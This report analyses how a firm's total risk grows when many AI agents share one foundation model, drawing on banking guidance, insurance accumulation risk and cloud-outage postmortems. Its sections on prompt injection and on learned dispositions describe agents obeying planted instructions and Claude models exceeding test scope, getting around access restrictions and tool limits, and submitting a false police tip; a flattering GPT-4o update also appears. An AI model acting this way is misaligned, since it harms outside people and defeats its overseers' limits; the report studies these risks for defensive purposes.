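# Measuring a firm's total risk when many of its AI agents run on one model

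## Why the risk of many agents is more than a list of single risks

Companies often run many AI agents on the same model. A company's *aggregate exposure* is the loss it could suffer across all its agents in one event or period, accounting for their tendency to fail together. The idea comes from banking, where supervisors have asked banks since 2011 to assess the combined risk of their statistical models as well as the risk of each one. Combined risk is a more pressing concern with agents because one company may have hundreds of them, and a single fault in the model they share can affect them all.

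A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose AI model used as the base for many applications. Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are examples. A developer trains the model at great cost on very large amounts of text and other data, and customers pay for access. The same model can summarise a contract, write a program or sort complaints, depending on the text it receives.

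An *agent* is a foundation model with instructions, tools and permissions that let it take actions as well as answer questions. Ordinary software sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a payments system or a customer database, and the model returns text naming a tool and how to use it. The software runs the tool, sends back the result, and repeats this until the task is complete. Two agents in one company can seem very different, with one chasing unpaid invoices and the other screening job applications, even though they differ only in a page of instructions and a set of permissions.

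### How one organisation ends up with so many

A firm can end up with many connected agents on one model without planning to. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's Gradient Institute, describe business units that each automate their own work, one process at a time. The units' agents then turn out to depend on each other. For example, an agent that handles new hires has to deal with the agents that set up computer access and payroll. Customer service may have separate agents for sorting requests, fixing technical problems and handling escalations. The agents tend to share a model because a firm that already has a contract and a security review for one model has little reason to pay for a second.

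The US defence department, though not a firm, shows how fast the number of agents in an organisation can grow. In December 2025, Gemini became the first model available on its internal AI portal, GenAI.mil. In March 2026, Google added Agent Designer, a tool for building agents for unclassified work, which it announced in *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026). In *Launch of Agent Designer*, the department, which now uses the name Department of War, invited all 3 million of its personnel to build agents without coding experience and share them with their teams. The suggested uses included writing after-action reports and analysing financial data.

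The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, had expected a handful of agents. Staff built more than 40,000 in the first week, according to Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, an article sponsored by Google. By mid-April there were over 103,000 agents and 1.1 million sessions, a Pentagon official said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Another official, speaking to DefenseScoop (2026), linked the uptake to staff losses that had left the remaining workers shorthanded. The sponsored article gives a later total of more than half a million agents.

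The rough average in April was eleven sessions per agent, which suggests that these counts include many agents that people built, tried and stopped using. The portal also no longer depends on one supplier. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the two additions on 31 August. But adding models to the portal does not by itself move the agents that people have already built with a Gemini tool.

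### Two agents, then forty

Suppose an insurer has 40 agents, all running on one foundation model. Some read claims, some answer customers, some write code, and a few can move money. One agent pays small claims, and another checks those payments for errors and fraud. For simplicity, assume each of these two fails badly in 1% of months. A run of wrong payments gets through only if both fail in the same month.

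Two failures are *independent* when learning of one leaves the chance of the other unchanged. Then, and only then, the chance that both happen is the product of the two chances. Here that would be 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one month in 10,000. The insurer would expect to see both failures in the same month about once in 830 years, so its risk committee could reasonably give other risks priority.

The general rule is

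P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where the last term is the chance that B fails in a month in which A fails. Now suppose that half of each agent's bad months come from a fault in the shared model that takes out both agents at once. Each agent still fails in 1% of months. But both now fail together in 0.5% of months, which is one month in 200, or about once in 17 years. (Chance coincidences between separate faults add another 0.0025%, which hardly matters.) That is some fifty times as often as the product suggests. Once the payment agent has failed, the chance that its checker has failed too is about one half.

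You can't tell from two agents' separate failure rates how often they fail together. If each fails in 1% of months, they could fail together in anywhere from none of those months to all of them.

Suppose that each of the 40 agents fails in 1% of months and that each failure costs $50,000. The average monthly loss is 40 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $20,000, whether or not the failures are independent, because averages add. A risk register that lists the agents line by line therefore gets the average right, but it can greatly understate the losses in bad months. If the failures are independent, five or more agents fail in the same month about once in 20,000 months. If half of each agent's failures come from a model fault that hits every agent at once, all 40 fail together in one month out of 200, at a cost of $2 million.

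A firm can add up the worst loss from every agent without estimating any probabilities. The sum is useful, but it doesn't show how often such a loss would occur, so it is little help in deciding what to spend on prevention. It may also understate the worst total loss. An agent's *exposure* is the loss it could cause before someone stops it, given its permissions and how long stopping it takes. The insurer probably assumed, when estimating the payment agent's exposure, that the checking agent works and raises an alarm within hours. If the same fault has disabled the checking agent, the payments continue and the loss exceeds the figure in the register.

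Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Much of their argument concerns agents that interact, where one agent's error becomes another's input. Their list of failure modes also includes "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Agents can share this vulnerability without ever exchanging a message.

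### The banking root

Banks faced a version of this problem long before they had AI agents. A bank may use hundreds of statistical models to estimate things such as the chance that a borrower will repay. If its mortgage, capital and pricing models all use the same forecast of house prices, a bad forecast makes all three wrong at once.

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. That guidance, known as SR 11-7, already covered aggregate risk. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes sound practice as assessing model risk "both individually and in aggregate". It attributes aggregate risk to interactions and dependencies among models,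 to reliance on common assumptions, data or methodologies, and to any other factor that could harm several models at once.

The guidance's passage on aggregate risk describes 40 agents on one foundation model well, but it is only two sentences long and gives no method for measuring that risk. Footnote 3 also excludes generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies leave banks to choose suitable controls for anything outside the scope, based on their own risk management practices. Even for the models the guidance does cover, the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it.

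The agencies did promise to come back to AI. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, they planned a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The law firm Orrick (2026) still described the request as a plan in May, and it does not seem to have appeared by early December. The consultation that the agencies had open in November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026), concerned outside suppliers. (A company that rents out a foundation model is an outside supplier, so the subject is at least a neighbouring one.)

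In the meantime, the OCC has given bank examiners a framework for examining how banks use AI, which it now calls "super intelligence", or SI. The framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), is dated 4 November and applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. But it tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate risk category, and it disclaims "any requirement to aggregate SI risk". Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm summary, points out that the framework sets no requirements for banks. The summary does, though, mention interdependencies as a factor a bank might use to classify an AI system, and concentrations as a matter the bank might report internally.

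There is a reasonable case for the OCC's approach, because banks already measure operational, compliance and credit risk, and a wrong payment costs the same whether a clerk or an agent made it. But a fault in a shared model can cause losses in several of these categories at once. If a bank books the payment agent's losses under operational risk and the lending agent's losses under credit risk, each total may look tolerable, and nobody is responsible for noticing that the same fault caused both.

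### One firm's exposure and the market's

Supervisors also worry about risks that extend beyond any single bank. In October 2026, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, citing six people familiar with the matter, that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. If many firms depend on one model, a single fault could hit all of them on the same day. This market-wide risk differs from one firm's aggregate exposure, and one can rise while the other falls.

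Suppose ten insurers of equal size each run all their agents on one model, and no two use the same model. A fault in one model can cripple one insurer while the other nine keep working. If every insurer instead splits its agents evenly between the same two models, a fault in one model can reach only half of each insurer's agents. That looks prudent to each insurer, but the same fault can now reach half the agents in the market, up from a tenth.

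A firm can use its records to work on its own exposure. It usually cannot see what AI systems its competitors run, and it has little reason to pay for the market's safety. But a fault that affects the whole market may increase the firm's own loss, because its backup supplier may be overwhelmed and outside help may be hard to find.

### What a firm has to find out

For the single firm, the measurement comes down to three questions, which are easy to run together.

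The insurer's 40 agents share a model, and very likely some tools and data sources too. Finding out what they share is largely a matter of keeping good records, and a patient firm can get close to a complete list.

The harm that could result when something agents share fails depends on what those agents can do, as well as how many there are. Half a million agents that draft memos may put less at risk than three that can send money. The OCC similarly says that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Reid and colleagues leave the size of the harm out of their analysis because it depends so heavily on the deployment, so a firm has to estimate it from its own knowledge of its accounts and systems.

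Agents that share a model can fail together, but a fault in the model may affect two agents with different tasks differently, and one may carry on unharmed. The arithmetic above for the payment agent and its checker was based on the assumption that half the failures were common to both. A real insurer would have to estimate that fraction, and it could not rely only on counting joint failures as they happened, because at a rate of one in 200 months it would wait about 17 years, on average, for the first.

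## Faults that reach every agent on the same model

A firm that can't wait 17 years to count joint failures can start by looking for the faults that would cause them. A *common fault* is a fault in something several agents share, such as a model version, a tool or a data source, that affects every agent relying on it. Insurers also have reason to list these faults, because one fault could lead many customers to file claims at once. They call this accumulation risk, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) traces it to six sources.

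Three model providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing that agents run on. A few application developers and tools, including payment platforms, also serve many agents. Some weaknesses are inherent in the technology, regardless of who built the model. Large numbers of agents can also interact in ways nobody planned, and a court ruling or a new law can make many firms liable for the same practice.

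All of these also matter inside a single firm, where agents take the place of customers. But in a firm with one model, faults in the model or in the service that delivers it reach the most agents. The table groups these faults by mechanism.

| Fault | How it starts | Which agents it reaches | How fast | How the firm would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed behaviour | The provider updates the model | Those set to use the newest version | At the switch | Test results or complaints shift after a certain date |
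| Serving error | A bug appears in the systems that run the model | A share of requests, which varies by model and sales channel | Hours to weeks | Scattered mistakes, with the service still up |
| Outage | The service stops answering | Every agent without a working backup | Seconds to minutes | Error messages |
| Lost access | The provider retires or withdraws the model, or a government forbids its use | Every agent on that model | At once, or after a notice period | A letter, or refused requests |
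| Reusable attack | Someone finds an input that the model mishandles | Every agent that reads text from outsiders | As fast as the attacker can send it | Strange actions, or a researcher's warning |
| Learned disposition | Training leaves the model with a tendency | Any agent whose task brings it out | Present from the first day, visible only now and then | A review of what the agents did |

### When the provider changes the model

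Providers keep changing their models after release. A customer can often choose between a name that always points to the newest version and a dated version that stays the same until the provider retires it. If a firm's agents use the first option, an update reaches all of them at the same time, even though nobody at the firm has changed anything.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, more flattering and agreeable. Many users found it sycophantic, to the point of reinforcing people's delusions, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, as Trout and colleagues recount. A firm whose agents ran on that version would have received no error message. The agents would have worked at their usual speed and cost, and the firm would have been slow to find the problem if it relied on complaints. Running the same test cases every day and watching for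 a jump in the results is quicker, but it only works if some of the cases test for the behaviour that changed, and few firms would have thought to test a claims agent for flattery.

An update can also raise a firm's exposure even if the new model has no flaw. Trout and colleagues point to the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose new capabilities changed the risks of using agents. At the insurer, an agent with overly broad permissions may have been harmless for a year because the old model was not skilled enough to misuse them. An upgrade increases the harm the agent could do with the same permissions.

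### Errors in serving the model

Answers can get worse even when the model stays the same. The provider runs the model on many chips, using software that sends each request to a server and turns the model's calculations into text. A bug in the chips or software can lower the quality of answers without causing an outage. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such bugs, which overlapped in August and September 2025.

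From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model, initially 0.8%, to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A second bug, from 25 August, occasionally assigned a high probability to text that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

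The third bug was in the compiler, which translates code for the chips. A model writes by calculating how probable each possible next piece of text is and picking among the most probable. The bug sometimes dropped the most probable one from the list. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until Anthropic removed the workaround because the company believed it had fixed the cause. The bug occurred only under certain conditions, which depended on unrelated details such as which operations ran before it, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

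The effect on a customer depended partly on where it bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two bugs affected neither service. Specifying a dated model version would not have protected a customer, because the version had not changed.

The share of bad requests is also a poor guide to the share of bad work. Suppose one of the insurer's agents makes 20 requests to settle a claim, and 0.8% of requests go wrong at random. The chance that a claim has at least one bad request is 1 − 0.992²⁰, or about 15%. At the peak rate of 16%, it would be 97%. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups were likely to go there too. If every request for a claim goes to the same server, only 0.8% of claims are affected, but all 20 requests in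 each of them go wrong. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so clustered errors may well do more damage, even though the average number of bad requests is the same.

### Why silent errors are harder to count than outages

Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug began. Its ordinary tests had missed the decline, and its privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to read. Each bug also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints surged on 29 August, Anthropic did not at first connect the surge with that day's change to its traffic.

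Customers have even less information. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's status notice on 9 September, and the notice dated the misrouting from 5 August to 4 September. Anyone relying on it learned which model and which weeks were affected only after the fix, when the agents had already acted on a month of answers.

Outages are much easier to count than silent errors, because each outage has a start, an end and an error code that anyone can observe from outside. To count silent errors, someone has to judge that an answer is wrong and then separate the new errors from those the agent was already making.

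The second step needs a lot of data. Suppose each of the insurer's 40 agents normally gets 2% of its outputs wrong, and staff check 50 outputs per agent each week. They expect one error per agent. A serving fault that adds 0.8 percentage points to every agent's error rate raises the expected number to 1.4. The team that owns an agent could not spot this from its own checks, because two or more errors turn up in about a quarter of normal weeks. If the insurer pools the checks from all 40 agents, it has 2,000 outputs, and the fault raises the expected number of errors from 40 to 56. Chance alone would produce a total that high only about one week in a hundred.

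### Outages and lost access

When the service goes down, all of the insurer's 40 agents stop within minutes, except any that have a backup. Whether this does harm depends on how the surrounding software handles a missing response. If the payment agent stops, claimants wait, but if the agent that checks payments stops and the software treats the lack of an objection as approval, wrong payments go through.

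Trout and colleagues write that most application developers keep a backup ready with a different provider, which limits how far one provider's failure can spread. A firm that built its own agents under a single contract may have no backup. A backup can also replace an outage with errors that go unnoticed, because agents that switch to a smaller or unfamiliar model keep running on instructions written and tested for another model, and the dashboard shows no interruption.

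The firm's insurance may not cover the loss. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers currently manage accumulation risk by excluding some of it, such as large outages at model providers, and by capping cover in the tens of millions of dollars. They also note that model providers, unlike the big cloud companies, do not yet have a record of high reliability.

Waiting does not restore lost access to a model, though the loss looks like an outage at first. A provider may retire an old model, withdraw one abruptly or close a customer's account, and a government may forbid a model's use. Trout and colleagues count retirement as an accumulation risk because many businesses have to change models at the same time. Each business must then test every agent on the replacement. If that takes three working days per agent and the insurer has two people who can do it, testing 40 agents takes 60 working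 days, or twelve weeks. The insurer can manage this as an ordinary project with six months' notice, but with a week's notice it must choose between leaving most of its agents switched off and running them untested.

### Inputs that work on many agents

Most agents read text that the firm did not write, such as emails, claim forms and web pages. A model does not reliably separate the text it should work on from the instructions it should follow, so an outsider can get an agent to carry out instructions planted in a document. This is called *prompt injection*. The weakness is present from the day the model goes into use, but it causes no harm until somebody finds a wording that works. The same wording, perhaps with small changes, may then work on every agent that runs on the model and reads outside text.

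At the insurer, such a document could arrive as an attachment to a claim. The agents that summarise claims, estimate damage and approve small payments would all read it, each with different permissions. Agents that handle only internal data would not, so this fault reaches fewer agents than an outage does, but the agents it reaches may well be the ones with access to money. The firm might notice nothing until it had lost money or records.

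The closest documented case Trout and colleagues cite is a vulnerability in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for customers to build agents. It affected every agent on the platform and could have leaked sensitive customer records. They attribute the vulnerability to the application developer, one layer above the model. They know only of demonstrations of attacks that work on nearly all agents everywhere. None of these attacks lasted or caused a major loss, which they attribute to how quickly the industry patches and replaces its software.

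A fast patch helps only the customers who receive it. A firm that keeps its agents on a fixed version of the model to avoid unwelcome updates may also be keeping a known weakness. Whether the firm accepts updates or not, its insurer is exposed to either a faulty update or an unpatched weakness.

### Dispositions learned in training

A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way across many kinds of task. It can appear without anyone attacking the model or breaking anything. It is easy to miss in testing because it does not appear every time.

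The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute had enabled internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the rate of about one in five is a poor guide to office work. As an illustration, though, if a disposition shows in one run in five, a tester who tries an agent five times has a 33% chance of missing it. If 40 agents then each meet a situation that can bring it out, about eight will act on it, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 7,500.

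Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers more ordinary work. Anthropic runs large numbers of Claude agents itself, to test its models and to help its researchers, so its position resembles the insurer's in that respect. It found four kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web-fetching tool.

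The tasks had little in common. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a news account of the report, describes a scientific analysis that needed a university's online tool, a local government's property map, and a statistics project by one of Anthropic's own researchers. In most cases, Claude showed what Anthropic calls "persistence", working around an obstacle instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given. Agents can share a disposition without any contact with each other. In its September assessment of some more serious incidents during hacking tests, Anthropic had noted that each involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents.

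The case that drew the most attention fits this pattern least well. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police an invented tip claiming to have seen someone in the area. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's provisional view that the model was producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone for a purpose.

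Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it. The police say they learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). So no outside complaint could have alerted Anthropic, and inside the company the run had simply finished.

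The order of the search probably added to the delay. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic began reviewing records of its agents' work in July, the month of the tip. It started with hacking tests in which internet access was supposed to be off. It later widened the search to tests that used the live web on purpose, where it first looked for incidents as serious as those it had already disclosed and found none. The milder cases emerged after that. This order makes sense for a company worried about its worst failures, but it means that ordinary work is reviewed last.

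Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those with no known incident, until it could confirm that its new monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". A narrower response would have required a list of the evaluations at risk, which Anthropic did not have. Its review was unfinished, the behaviour had already appeared in unrelated tasks, and a written rule had failed to cover the form in Philadelphia. Internet access was the only thing that all the harmful actions required. Anthropic also began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It said it would change its training, but acknowledged that training alone is not enough for now. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action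 before it runs and alerts a person.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. As Rijo points out, it did not publish the number of incidents, the number of records it reviewed or the share of runs in which these behaviours appeared, so another firm can't take a failure rate from the report. The report does show that one disposition appeared in several unrelated workflows, and in more than one model. Trout and colleagues expect a provider's different model families to fail in different ways, which would reduce the effect of a common fault. That is plausible for many bugs, but the persistence cases include both Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5, so the insurer should not assume that moving half its agents to another model from the same provider would remove a disposition from those agents.

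### Why one fault looks different in each agent

Suppose an update makes the insurer's model too agreeable, as happened with the GPT-4o update. The agent that reads claims accepts weak accounts of damage, and the insurer overpays. The customer service agent promises refunds that the policy does not allow. The agent that reviews code approves a flawed change because the programmer's note sounds confident. The agent that checks payments accepts whatever reason the payment agent gives. A fifth agent, which copies policy numbers from forms into a database, works as before because its task doesn't require it to judge what anyone says or requests.

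The model's tendency is the same in all five agents. An agent's instructions determine how often the tendency appears, and its tools and permissions determine the consequences. A strict instruction, such as one to reject any claim without a photograph, may suppress the fault in one agent while agents without that instruction remain exposed.

The problems also surface at different times. A customer complains about a refused refund the same day, auditors find the overpayments at the end of the quarter, and the flawed code may run for months before it breaks. The insurer would then have three or four incidents with different owners and dates, each with a reasonable local explanation. The teams could connect them if every incident record gave the model version, the date the agent acted and the date somebody noticed.

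## What failures in cloud services and software supply chains teach

Few firms publish accounts of what went wrong with their AI agents. Companies that run cloud services or distribute software often publish accounts of their own failures, with times to the minute. These cases resemble the insurer's in that many customers relied on one component, which failed for all of them at once.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud rent out computers, storage and databases. Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' own computers. The Python Package Index (PyPI) is a public library of free code written in Python, a language used in much AI software.

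Most of the details below come from the operators: CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), an account by Cloudflare (2025), and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's report in full.

| Case | Trigger | What the victims shared | Scale | Time to recover | Missing control |
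|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log4Shell, December 2021 | A flaw in a component that keeps logs | Log4j, a part of many Java programs | Business software worldwide | Weeks or months | A list of where the component was |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A file that called for a value the software did not supply | One file of attack patterns | Over 8 million Windows machines | About 99% back within ten days | Sending the file to a few machines first |
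| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A policy record with blank fields | Records copied worldwide in seconds | Google's cloud and office services | 40 minutes to switch off the faulty code, up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region | Error handling, and a way to turn on new code gradually |
| AWS, October 2025 | A timing error that emptied an address record | One database service in one region | ChatGPT, Venmo, Snapchat and many others | 14.5 hours | A second check before overwriting the record, and a recovery procedure |
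| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A database change that doubled the size of a file | A file sent to every machine on the network | X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many others | About 3 hours for most traffic, nearly 6 for the rest | A check on files the company made itself |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Attackers published two versions containing malware | A package that routes calls to AI models | Over 119,000 downloads | 2 hours 32 minutes to block the versions, longer to replace stolen passwords | Fixed package versions |

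### Changes that reach every machine at once

CrowdStrike's software looks for attacks by comparing a computer's activity with patterns in files the company sends out. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but the software supplied values for only 20. This did no harm for five months, because every pattern accepted any value in the last field, so the software never had to read it. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a particular value in field 21. The software tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed. More than 8 million machines got stuck restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

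CrowdStrike had run the new pattern through an automatic checker, which approved the file because it worked from the same definition with 21 fields. The insurer's payment agent and its checker have the same weakness because they share a model.

CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that Linux and Mac computers did not use the file and kept working. A firm with a mixture of systems therefore kept some of its computers running, though it had probably not chosen the mixture for that reason.

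From 29 May 2025, Google rolled out a new version of Service Control region by region. This program decides whether to accept each request to Google's cloud. The new version contained faulty code that ran only when a certain kind of policy record arrived. None arrived during the rollout, so releasing the code gradually gave no warning of the fault. On 12 June, one arrived with some fields blank. According to Ventrata's copy of the report, Google copies these records to every region within seconds because it manages customers' usage limits globally. Service Control then began crashing in every region.

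The file that brought down Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 lists the traits a machine-learning model considers when estimating whether a website visitor is a person or a bot. Cloudflare sends a fresh copy to its whole network every few minutes. That day, a change to database permissions produced duplicate entries in the file. The software could handle 200 traits, over three times the 60 or so in use, but the new file exceeded that limit and the software crashed.

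Cloudflare was making the database change in stages, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Every five minutes the system produced either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database it used, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, coincidentally went down too. They took about three hours to find the bad file and stop sending it.

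CrowdStrike now releases security updates in stages and lets customers choose where and when to accept them. Slow updates leave customers unprotected because attackers change their methods quickly, but CrowdStrike decided that the risk of releasing updates fast was too high.

The failures at CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare all spread through a file or record that a program reads, not through a new version of the program. The insurer could make the same mistake if it tested a new model on two agents for two weeks, but let an edit to a shared prompt template or a list of approved repair shops reach all 40 agents within a minute.

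### Backups that need the failed part

The AWS outage began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs look up DynamoDB's network address in a DNS record. AWS runs three copies of the program that updates this record, each in a separate zone, so that updates continue if one zone fails.

On the night of 19 October 2025, one of the three copies was running slowly. It had checked at the start that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached the DynamoDB record, a second copy had installed an even newer list and was deleting old ones. The slow copy overwrote the newer list with its old one, which the second copy then deleted, leaving the record empty. The deletion also left the system in a state that none of the copies could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

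The three copies protected well against the loss of a building, but not against an error in their shared logic that could occur only because there was more than one copy. An insurer is in a similar position if it has three copies of an agent vote on each large claim. The vote removes random slips, but if the model tends to accept weak evidence, all three copies will probably vote the same way.

AWS's automatic switching to backups later made things worse. A service that spreads traffic across machines tests each machine and removes any that fail. During the recovery, it tested new machines before their network connections were ready, so it repeatedly removed healthy machines and put them back. The extra work slowed the tests, and the system responded by taking whole zones' capacity out of use. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the automatic switching, and the connection errors cleared.

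Cloudflare was partway through replacing its core software and still had the old version, which served as a partial backup. Engineers moved two services to the old version at 13:05, and errors fell. But it read the same oversized file, and although it did not crash, it gave wrong bot scores.

Backups can also fail for ordinary physical reasons. Google Cloud (2026) reported that when a three-millisecond voltage drop hit a data centre in the Netherlands in July 2026, backup power failed to take over on one of the two supply lines. Most of the affected machines switched to the other line, but one row overloaded a breaker and lost power completely. The main cooling also stopped, and building work had disabled the spare cooling. The hall reached 44°C, and some services were down for nearly 15 hours.

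In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) studied why internet services with so many spare parts kept failing. They collected 1,247 news stories and company reports on 597 unplanned outages at 32 services between 2009 and 2015. They concluded that a spare part helps only if the system detects the failure, switches over correctly and finds the spare working, and they found outages that began at each of these steps.

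The backup works only if all three steps work. If each one works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the backup works only 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time. An insurer that has signed a contract with a second model provider but never switched an agent over has no data on how often any of the three steps works.

Of the 32 services, 25 fell short of the common standard of 99.9% availability, averaging more than 8.8 hours of downtime a year. Ten were down for more than 88 hours in their worst year. Gunawi and colleagues call these figures minimums, since the public does not hear of every outage and only 69% of the reported ones came with a duration. Older services did not do noticeably better than young ones, though they also attract more press coverage. The data are more than a decade old, so they are weak evidence of how reliable any provider is now.

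### Recovery tools caught in the same failure

Google told customers about its outage roughly an hour after the crashes began, because its status page ran on the systems that had failed. Some customers also ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud, so their alarms did not go off and they could not tell whether their services had stopped.

Most Cloudflare customers could not log in to the control panel where they manage their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile had stopped loading. The machines that needed CrowdStrike's correction kept crashing soon after they started, which made them hard to repair remotely.

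AWS engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could continue with the rest of the recovery. Customers could not open or read support cases for almost three hours. The support site had moved to another region, as designed, and had a rule for ignoring a certain account-data system if that system did not respond. The rule did not cover invalid responses, so when the system returned invalid data, the support site used it and locked out legitimate customers.

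The original fault may also account for only a small part of the total delay. AWS restored the DynamoDB record in 2 hours 37 minutes, less than a fifth of the outage. By then the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them, and it tried to register them all again. There were so many that the attempts expired before they could finish, and each expired attempt went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before limiting new work and restarting the system piece by piece.

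Google had a milder version of the problem when copies of Service Control restarted together in its largest regions and overloaded the database they all read from. Smaller regions recovered first.

The insurer's 40 agents would also return to a day's backlog of claims. If they all start on it at once, the claims database may slow down or the model provider may refuse requests above the insurer's limit. A loss estimate that counts losses only until the provider announces a fix will therefore be too low. The insurer should also ask what tools its staff would use to investigate. If they read the agents' records with an assistant that runs on the same model, and have a coding agent on that model write the repair, the fault also affects the tools they are using to fix it.

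### Dependencies nobody had listed

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. In December 2021 its users learned that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a certain piece of text, a flaw soon known as Log4Shell. The volunteers who maintain Log4j issued fixes quickly. But many firms did not know where they had it. Log4j often came inside a product they had bought, or inside a component of a component, and no inventory mentioned it. Firms spent much of their effort on searching, not on repair. (The attack itself looks a little like prompt injection, in that the server received text and treated part of it as a command.)

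The compromise of LiteLLM in March 2026 involved software more closely tied to AI agents. LiteLLM is a package that lets a program call models from many providers through one interface. A firm may well install it to avoid relying on a single provider, but the firm then relies on LiteLLM to reach all of them.

The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their own code. They then published two versions of LiteLLM containing malware that collected passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets and sent them to an outside server. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time automatically took the newest version, so the malware spread without anyone choosing to install it. The number of victims may be lower than the 119,000 downloads, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day.

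LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that some users may have received the package without asking for it, because an agent framework or another tool included it. Customers who ran the company's official packaged version were not affected, because it locked the versions of its components. LiteLLM published scripts that search a firm's build records for the two bad versions of the package. A firm without those records would have had to check its machines one at a time.

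LiteLLM says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to removal. A firm's estimate of how long it was exposed would therefore differ nearly fourfold depending on which figure it used. PyPI's figure is better, because PyPI removed the versions and breaks the time into stages, with 79 minutes until the first report and 72 more until it blocked the package. LiteLLM also tells users to check installations over a period of more than five hours.

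Blocking the package did not end the danger either, because stolen keys work until somebody replaces them, even if a firm deletes the malware within minutes. If the insurer's 40 agents share one gateway, it may hold the keys to everything the agents use.

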